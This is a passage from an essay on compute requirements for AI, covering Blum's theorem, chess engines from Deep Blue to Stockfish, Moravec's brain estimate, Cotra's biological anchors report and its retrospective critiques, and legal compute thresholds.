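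A simplified example shows why this needs inputs of unlimited length. Suppose that each program takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps its predecessor took:

| Input length | First program | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |

At length 3 the fourth program takes one step, and no program can take fewer. The improvements can continue forever only because there are always longer inputs where they still help. On any finite set of inputs, the improvements eventually stop and some program is the fastest.

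A test of chess or speech recognition is finite, so Blum's theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem probably wouldn't matter even for unlimited versions of such tasks. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) notes that the function in Blum's theorem "relies on an artificial construction". Zwirn (2013) reports in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way, but this has not been proved.

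However, many problems whose solutions are easy to check have an asymptotically optimal program, according to a theorem of Levin's that Zwirn cites. This means that no other program beats it by more than a constant factor as inputs grow. Choosing a chess move isn't obviously such a problem, because checking that a move is best can be about as hard as finding it. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) describes one algorithm that is at most five times slower than the fastest program for any well-defined problem, apart from some added terms. Hutter avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness.

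But none of this produces a threshold in MIPS. Hutter's algorithm searches through proofs while it runs. The time this takes matters less as inputs grow, but it could be far longer than the whole calculation for one chess position. The theory also ignores constant factors, and a compute threshold depends on them. Deep Blue's rating and Stockfish 8's requirement differ by a factor of 44,000, which an asymptotic analysis could treat as no difference.

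Levin's reason for ignoring constant factors is that a machine with a larger alphabet of symbols can do several of an ordinary machine's steps at once, so the number of steps depends on what one step can do. Deep Blue's chips are a practical example. Each chip evaluated a chess position in one operation, which Hsu estimated would take up to 40,000 ordinary instructions. A task therefore has a minimum number of instructions only for a stated set of instructions.

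### When the cheapest answer is a list

A fixed test has a minimum compute requirement, but it may be absurdly low. For a speech test with 1,000 recordings, a program could store all 1,000 transcripts and identify each recording from a few of its sound values. It would make no mistakes and need almost no compute. Nobody could write this program without first having the transcripts, but it still counts when the minimum is taken over all possible programs.

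The same is true of a chess match. If Kasparov always answered the same moves in the same way, some program could have beaten him in six games by printing a short list of moves, using less memory than a pocket calculator has. The hard part is finding the list in advance, and *R*min doesn't include the computation needed to do that.

The minimum is meaningful again if the tester chooses the questions after the program is finished, from a range too wide to anticipate, and if the memory limit is too small for a table of all possible answers. Chess easily meets the second condition. A game whose positions take 13 bytes to write down can have up to 2¹⁰⁴ of them, or about 2 × 10³¹, and a chess position takes more than 13 bytes.

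Under these conditions, there is a fixed minimum speed at which some program in 8 megabytes of memory can play at Kasparov's level. In principle, one could find that speed by testing every possible program. But 8 megabytes can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, so in practice the minimum speed will stay unknown unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut.

### Is there a floor in practice?

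The compute requirement could still stop falling at a point researchers can recognise. The best evidence is in *Measuring hardware overhang*, where a smaller gain on very slow machines led hippke to suspect diminishing returns.

hippke's later table of halvings suggests why. Near Kasparov's level, Stockfish 8 loses roughly 130 Elo points each time its compute is cut in half. Version 11 was about 150 points stronger than version 8 on modern hardware. If the whole improvement carried over to a 486, it would be worth slightly more than one halving, and would reduce the requirement from 68 MIPS to about 30. Near the top of the table, where a halving costs far fewer points, the same 150 points are worth a factor of more than 20. Equal gains in playing strength therefore save less and less compute as the machine gets slower.

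This is decent evidence that programs like Stockfish are approaching a floor, perhaps within a factor of ten of 68 MIPS, but weaker evidence about other kinds of program. Few developers have tried to write the best possible engine for a 486. More competition might lower the compute needed, as it did for small language models, which took much less compute to train once people competed to reduce it. A different way of playing chess could also change how strength depends on compute, although the neural-network engine that hippke tried did worse on slow machines.

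Even if there is a floor on the compute needed for chess, it wouldn't have helped a forecaster in 1998. By the time the requirement showed signs of levelling off, it was already tens of thousands of times lower than Deep Blue's rated computing power.

### The chess forecast, worked through

Moravec's check of his brain figure against chess looks very different with later programs:

| System | Compute (MIPS) | Factor below 100 million |
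|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 3,000,000 | 33 |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | 15,000 | 6,700 |
| Stockfish 8, 2016 | 68 | 1.5 million |

The figure for Deep Junior is the peak speed of the computer it ran on when it drew with Kasparov, and the figure for Stockfish 8 comes from games between slowed-down engines.

Three million MIPS is 44,000 times as much as 68 MIPS, a difference of 15.4 doublings. Hardware would need 23 years to make up that difference if it doubled every 18 months, Moravec's figure for the 1980s, or 15 years if it doubled every year, his figure for the late 1990s. If Stockfish 8 needs about 160 MIPS, as some speed measurements suggest, the difference is 14.2 doublings, or 21 years at the 18-month pace. The uncertainty about Stockfish therefore affects the estimate less than the assumed pace of hardware does.

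We can turn these factors into dates by asking when an ordinary desktop computer could play like Kasparov. If we start from the 70 MIPS of a 1994 machine and double it every 18 months, a threshold of 68 MIPS gives 1994, 15,000 gives late 2005, 3 million gives 2017 and 100 million gives about 2025. hippke thought the PC engines of the day reached Kasparov's level around 2006. That agrees well with the date from Deep Junior, as one would expect, since Deep Junior was a program of that period running on general-purpose hardware.

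Now take the claim that world-champion chess needs 3 million MIPS and score it by each of the five meanings:

- As the compute at first success, it is right, but only because Moravec took the number from the first success.
- As the requirement at the scoring date, it was 200 times too high in 2003 and 44,000 times too high in 2016.
- As the minimum over all programs, it is at least 44,000 times too high. Later discoveries can make this verdict worse but never better.
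- As the cost for a named program, it is still right, if the program is a typical PC engine of the 1990s that searches as many positions as Deep Blue. Hsu's higher count of instructions per position would make it 8 million, but no new algorithm can change it.
- As the cost of reproducing whatever Kasparov's brain does when he plays, it can't be scored, because none of these engines tries to reproduce that.

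### How much of his brain did Kasparov use?

To reconcile Deep Blue's rating with his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec had supposed that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) puts the efficiency at 3%, adds that "hardly anyone else" could achieve it, and concludes that chess supports his estimate.

Let *B* be the compute of the whole brain, ε the efficiency with which a champion applies it to chess, and *C* the compute a machine needs to play as well. Moravec's argument is that

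$$C = \varepsilon B$$

He took his figure for *C* from Deep Blue and his figure for *B* from the retina. Nobody had measured ε, so he calculated it by dividing *C* by *B* and then judged the result plausible. But ε becomes 1/6,700 with Deep Junior's figure for *C* and 1/1,500,000 with Stockfish 8's, even though Kasparov's brain is the same in every case.

Even for Deep Blue, the fraction ε is uncertain. It is about 1/12 by Hsu's count of instructions. But Hsu also equated a single chip with a supercomputer executing 100 billion instructions a second. If all 480 chips had run at that speed, the machine would have rated 48 million MIPS, and ε would have been about 1/2.

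Other estimates of the brain's computing power pass the same check. The 10 million MIPS that Moravec preferred in the mid-1980s implies that Kasparov used 30% of his brainpower, and Sandberg's 10 billion implies about 1/3,300. Unless we have an independent reason to prefer 1/30, Deep Blue doesn't support one estimate over the others.

The check could fail only if ε came out above 1, meaning that a machine needs more compute than a whole brain to match a human player. But a successful program gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. If Deep Blue had rated 300 million MIPS, Moravec could have said, correctly, that a better program would need less. So no chess result could have refuted his figure for the brain as long as ε was a free parameter.

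Once ε is fixed in advance, the check can fail, and it does. If Kasparov's efficiency was 1/30, Stockfish 8's 68 MIPS implies a brain of about 2,000 MIPS, only twice what Moravec assigned to the retina.

The best reply on Moravec's behalf is that brains are extremely inefficient at tasks they didn't evolve for, and that 1/30 was a bad guess. He made the general point himself in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he wrote that longhand arithmetic takes tens of billions of neurons to process one digit a second. He put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, against 100 million MIPS for the brain, which is an efficiency of less than one part in 100 trillion. Next to this, one part in 1.5 million for chess isn't implausibly low. We would expect chess players to do better than people doing long division, because they can at least use their skill at recognising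 patterns.

This reply also fits the level of detail Moravec specified. His estimate was for programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and Stockfish doesn't imitate neurons. Its success on a slow machine shows that a person's chess is easy to match without imitating the brain, which could still be hard.

I think the reply keeps chess from refuting the figure of 100 million MIPS, but Moravec could then no longer use chess to support it. The figure would rest on the retina alone. He would also need to say on which tasks brains are efficient, or he could use the same excuse for every task.

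He had an answer to that too, since he called people "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation". If ε is near 1 for perception, a vision program would be a much better test than a chess program. The retina would be the place to start, because a program that did everything it does with far less than 1,000 MIPS would directly lower his estimate for the brain. The compute needed to classify a photograph at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, so a similar fall is possible for the retina's work. That would lower the estimate for the retina to 56 MIPS and, by Moravec's scaling, the estimate for the brain to 5.6 million MIPS.

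### What a success or a failure can refute

If a program does a task with less compute than the threshold, it permanently refutes the claim that the task needs at least that much. *R* never rises, so once a program has reached Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, the claim that this level takes 3 million MIPS stays refuted.

A failure above the threshold is much weaker evidence against it. In 1996, a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, an earlier version lost a match to him, winning one game, drawing two and losing three. It had far more computing power than a 486. A claim then that 68 MIPS was enough to play at Kasparov's level would have seemed plainly wrong, and with the methods of 1996 it probably was. Twenty years later, the same level of play required about 68 MIPS. The 1996 loss showed only that the methods of that year, as IBM used them, were not enough.

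One good program can therefore expose a threshold that is too high, while a threshold that is too low can survive any number of bad programs. But failures still count for something when people have searched hard. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone tries, that the stated compute is enough, and let *d* be the probability that researchers would have found a working program by now if it is. After they fail, the probability that it is enough falls to

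$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With *p* = 0.5, it falls only to 0.44 after a cursory search (say, *d* = 0.2), but to 0.09 after a thorough one (*d* = 0.9).

McCarthy's belief in 1976 that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence is hard to judge. Researchers worked on machines of about 1 MIPS for three decades without achieving it. Moravec told Hanson that one minor reason they kept using such slow machines was the view, which McCarthy and others passed on to their students, that AI didn't need more. Those decades of failure should lower confidence in McCarthy's claim. But most of this work ended around 1990, when faster machines became cheap, so hardly anyone has tried to reach human-level intelligence at 1 MIPS with the methods discovered since.

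## Can a forecast allow for the decline in advance?

A forecaster who expects methods to improve can allow for this by stating how much compute a task needs with a given year's methods and how fast that amount will fall. For the invented task, a flat forecast of 1,000 MIPS was right only in 2004. A forecast of 4,000 MIPS with the methods of 2000, halving every two years, would have been right on every date.

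If *R*₀ is the requirement in the base year *t*₀ and *h* is the halving time, the forecast is

$$R(t) = R_0 \times 2^{-(t-t_0)/h}$$

The drawback is that *h* can be wrong too, and an error in it grows every year:

| Halving time | Fall in the requirement over ten years |
|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 7-fold |
| 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| 16 months | 180-fold |
| 8 months | 33,000-fold |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 10-billion-fold |

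Two forecasters may agree on the initial compute requirement, but one expects it to halve every 2.5 years and the other every eight months. Their estimates will differ by a factor of two after one year, 45 after five years, and 2,000 after ten. Both rates are realistic. The first is typical of the best-known forecast of this kind, and the second is close to a later estimate for language models.

### Effective compute

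Forecasters often put the improvement on the other side of the comparison. They keep the threshold at its base-year value and count each operation as worth more as methods improve. Effective compute is physical compute *C* multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency gain *A* since the base year. Since *A* = *R*₀/*R*(*t*),

$$C \ge R(t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad C \times A \ge R_0$$

In the invented example, a 2,000-MIPS machine in 2002 has an effective compute of 4,000 MIPS by the standards of 2000, just enough for the task.

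Hernandez and Brown used this idea to estimate how far the largest AI experiments had advanced between 2012 and 2018. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over those years. They multiplied that growth by ShuffleNet's 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They did not use the 44-fold efficiency gain because that result dates from 2019.

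Effective compute here means the compute needed to scale up 2012 models, with no new ideas, until they matched the abilities of 2018 models. An earlier idea was to base the definition on what an elite team in 2012 could have done with an enormous budget, but nobody can observe that.

Hernandez and Brown call the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, and both factors are doubtful. The factor of 25 comes from image recognition, whereas many of the largest training runs were for programs that play games or process language. They thought 25 was probably too low, having seen faster gains in those fields, such as 8-fold in a year for Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2. In both of these cases, though, one research group was improving its own program.

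The 300,000-fold estimate may be too high, since Epoch AI later judged that the OpenAI analysis overstated the growth of compute. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling time of about six months for the largest models since 2010, which gives only about 4,000-fold growth in six years. Effective compute would then have risen about 100,000-fold, a seventy-fifth of the original estimate. Multiplying compute growth by the efficiency gain also assumes that a gain measured at AlexNet's level applies to far larger training runs, which is false if the gain depends on scale.

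### Cotra's declining requirement

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much training compute this would take with 2020 methods, then projected when better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable.

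She took the human brain as evidence that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. There is no single obvious way to estimate training compute from a brain, so she used several, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons.

Three other anchors are based on how much data a neural network would need if it did about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This could be seconds for finishing a sentence and years for running a company. The genome anchor is also based on the brain's speed, but its model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

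Each anchor came with its own rate of decline and its own limit on how far better methods could ever lower the requirement:

| Anchor | Weight | Training FLOP with 2020 methods | Halving time | Limit on total gain | Years to reach the limit | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 23 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold | 20 | 4 |
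| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 30 | 6 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 20 | 6 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 27 | 8 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 33 | 10 |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The FLOP figures are medians of wide distributions. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. Summaries usually put the halving time at two to three years, though it is longer for the lifetime anchor.

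The last two columns are arithmetic, assuming that the requirement falls steadily until it reaches the limit. At Cotra's rates, no limit takes effect before 2040. But if a forecaster corrects the rate to threefold a year and keeps the same limits, all the improvement is over by about 2030. A forecaster who raises the rate substantially therefore has to reconsider the limits too.

Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, her assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

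Her main source for the rate of decline was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also used their figure for mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of these problems halved every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such programs designed the set and did the analysis. Paul Christiano told her that Grace's six fields were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

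Cotra chose longer halving times than most of this evidence suggested. She argued that researchers can tune their methods directly to a benchmark like ImageNet, but not to a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish how much slower the decline should be. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other, and that she expected many readers to change the numbers.

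### Where the forecast went wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) blames the rate of algorithmic progress for most of the error. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's model by allowing AI to speed up AI research. Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's more recent figures.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but on Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithmic progress to contribute a factor of 1.3 a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Their forecasts therefore imply that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Epoch AI found. Because these growth factors multiply, the fair way to split the forecast's shortfall between them is by logarithms, which attributes about three quarters of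 it to algorithmic progress.

Alexander thinks that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations. A rough calculation supports him. He describes the distance from the models of 2020 to the anchors as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². At a constant yearly growth factor *g*, covering it takes 12/log₁₀ *g* years:

| Growth assumed | Factor per year | Years to cover 10¹² |
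|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042 and the last gives 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow over the century.

Choosing the wrong horizon, and so the wrong starting requirement, can still shift the date by a decade, so Alexander's further claim that the choice hardly matters at this scale seems too strong. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Her short and long horizons differ by a factor of 10 million, which takes 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold a year and 7 years at 10.7-fold.

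Alexander attributes the low rate to the choice of AlexNet's accuracy as the target. He argues that it was an easy target, where researchers had already found most of the savings, and that progress on harder tasks is faster. That may be true of language models, but the ImageNet measurements give it little support. Cotra's own adjustment also caused part of the error. A 16-month halving time means a factor of 1.7 a year, but she used 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about a third of the distance from 1.3 to 3.0. With 1.7, the twelve orders of magnitude would still have taken 18 years.

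The figure of 3.0 is less certain than the comparison suggests. If the true rate is near 1.5 times a year, towards the low end of the estimates for language models, Cotra's 1.3 was only slightly too low. If it is nearer 10 times a year, she was much further off than Alexander says.

The outcome is also still unknown. No one had built a machine generally as capable as people when Alexander wrote, so he compares Cotra's forecast with what forecasters now expect. Davidson let AI speed up research in the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, and the predicted date moved to 2030. The new growth rates therefore account for thirteen of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030.

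### Could the numbers have been chosen to fit the date?

One reader of the retrospective doubted that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's conclusion. The reader suggested that social pressure may have made a date around 2050 seem reasonable, and that if one estimate had made the date earlier, Cotra would have adjusted others to make it later again. The reader saw this as the motivated thinking most people do, not as deceit.

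Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in this case, because hardly anyone else had tried to measure algorithmic progress. The reader pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved her median earlier, to about 2040. It listed around five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in other ways. The reader also conceded that the suspicion is very hard to disprove.

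The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it appeared, replacing each number with what he believed, and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked why people don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions. Another participant compared the model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The multiplication is valid, but the answer is only as good as the inputs, and Drake's original inputs allowed anything from a thousand to 100 million civilisations.

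A forecaster can reach almost any date by adjusting *h*, which is a real weakness of a declining threshold. But the assumed rate also makes the forecast easier to check, because researchers can compare the predicted decline with measurements long before anyone trains a transformative model. Cotra's halving times implied that the requirement would fall between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold from 2020 to 2025. At threefold a year, it would fall 243-fold over the same period.

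A range of rates would also have shown how uncertain the rate was. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed at the time that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the research organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered the halving times as single values, and argued that treating them as distributions would have widened the forecast. The table of ten-year falls supports his argument. A halving time of 2.5 years gives a 16-fold fall and one of eight months gives a 33,000-fold fall, so if both are equally plausible, no single rate can represent them.

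Later forecasters have tried to predict the rate of decline from its causes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE kept Cotra's way of setting the training requirement, but divided AI research into many tasks that machines gradually take over. The rate can then change over time, depending on how much of the research machines can do and how much compute is available for experiments, but the models also need more inputs that nobody has measured well.

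### Does a brain tell us anything about a machine's requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a threshold taken from biology cannot yield a reliable forecast, whatever rate of decline the forecaster assumes. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue with invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

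On his account, the arrival date depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute building one takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. A brain shows how much compute evolution needed with its own methods. That is one point on a curve whose shape we don't know, and human engineers will work at other points.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand less about how either turns computation into thought.

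Yudkowsky points out that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do as a long series of quick steps. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't true in general, so some tasks must take far less compute on a chip. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. This shows that biology is wasteful, although wasting energy doesn't necessarily mean wasting operations. He is therefore confident that a mind could run on less compute than a brain uses, but he doesn't think we can predict from this when anyone will build one.

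Cotra's declining requirement was meant to deal with changing methods. Yudkowsky's answer is that developers won't carry out the approach she imagined at a lower cost. They will switch to a different approach, with a cost that hers can't predict. He suggested testing her rate on the past. If requirements halve every two to three years, then:

- someone using only methods from before the transformer should be able to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, with about twice its compute;
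- someone using only the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo.

The first test counts against Cotra's rate, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of about 7. A faster rate could pass, since a threefold gain each year allows for a factor of 9 over two years.

The Go test is harder to correct in advance. Hernandez and Brown guess that a 2013 learning program would have needed at least a thousand times AlphaGo's compute, but assuming even a threefold decline each year allows for a drop of only about 27-fold over three years. The search programs of 2006 might never have reached AlphaGo's level with any amount of compute. Cotra acknowledged that breakthroughs can make an impossible task feasible, but her halving times describe steady improvement.

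### A bound on the date

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the report. It estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, which gives a rough latest date. It doesn't predict that they will build it that way. On this reading, Yudkowsky's confidence that better methods will appear doesn't undermine the bound, but is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, because a cheaper method could arrive first.

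Yudkowsky had anticipated this in the dialogue. The bound holds only if the 2020 route would work at all, and he mostly expected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imaginary opponent objected that if the route works, Cotra's date is a useful upper bound, and if it might fail, Yudkowsky can't also say that the date is predictably too late. He conceded that the objection had some merit. His reply was that the biological estimate provides very little information, and that he believes for other reasons that her dates are too late.

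Carl Shulman defended the broader approach in the comments. He argued that forecasters should pay most attention to compute, without ignoring other factors, because compute has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early days of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He thought Moravec's method was "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI abilities were years behind Moravec's schedule, but a boom that depended heavily on compute had begun at roughly the compute levels Moravec had identified.

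Readers disagree about how badly Moravec missed. Yudkowsky has a fictional Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Other readers checked *Mind Children* and found that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power in 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. On their reading, he expected machines to match people somewhere between those dates or later, so the lack of human-level AI in 2010 doesn't refute him.

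Vanessa Kosoy argued that research accumulates, so even a constant number of researchers keeps improving algorithms, and slow growth in their number doesn't make algorithms unimportant. Shulman's defence doesn't solve this problem. She also asked what it means to state a requirement in "2020 FLOP" if 2020 methods stop improving before they reach the target, as old methods sometimes do. Another participant answered that 10³⁵ operations would probably suffice even with 2020 methods. That is a guess about how far those methods scale, and experiments can partly settle the disagreement.

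### What would settle it?

Scaling is the most direct test so far. Alexander reports that performance has mostly kept improving with effective compute, as earlier trends predicted, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation that GPT-style models would level off soon after GPT-3. He also reports that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described has appeared, and he counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a visible but small break. This supports the assumption that 2020-style methods can make good use of much more compute, which strengthens Karnofsky's bound.

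We would learn less from it about the anchors. When someone trains a transformative model, we could multiply its training compute by the efficiency gain since 2020 and compare the result with Cotra's table. But the table spans thirteen orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so a result somewhere in that range would only weakly support the idea that brains can be used to predict how much compute machines need. A result close to the medium horizon, to which Cotra gave the most weight, would be stronger support. If the model used a method with no counterpart in 2020, Kosoy's objection would apply and the conversion might be impossible.

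Karnofsky's bound is easier to test but can fail in only one way. It is wrong if developers exceed the requirement for 2020 methods by a wide margin and nothing transformative follows. An early success is consistent with the bound, whether it came from steady improvement or an unforeseen method. A forecaster who gave a median of 2050 can't defend it the same way, because that median means later dates are as likely as earlier ones.

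To support the importance of hardware, Shulman listed evidence that doesn't depend on brains. It includes tests of old and new programs on both old and new machines, studies of whether compute or labour better predicts progress in a field, and what happened when the supply of compute changed suddenly, as when researchers began using graphics chips for general calculation. If progress speeds up and slows down with hardware, his case is stronger. If large advances keep coming while hardware stands still, a forecaster should give more weight to knowledge, as Yudkowsky does.

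### Thresholds in law

A legal compute threshold, which applies special rules to training runs above a stated size, goes out of date in the same way. Pilz and colleagues describe how more efficient training lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each developer get more from the same budget (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others acquire it later with training runs that may fall below the threshold. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that a government using such a threshold to prevent dangerous models would have to keep lowering it. At the rates he cites, 3-fold to 60-fold a year, it would have to fall by a factor of 27 to 216,000 in three years. Lower thresholds also mean monitoring smaller groups of chips, and Barnett thinks the approach would probably become unworkable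 if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. He therefore proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, which would slow the decline in required compute, though he expects these restrictions to be hard to verify between countries.
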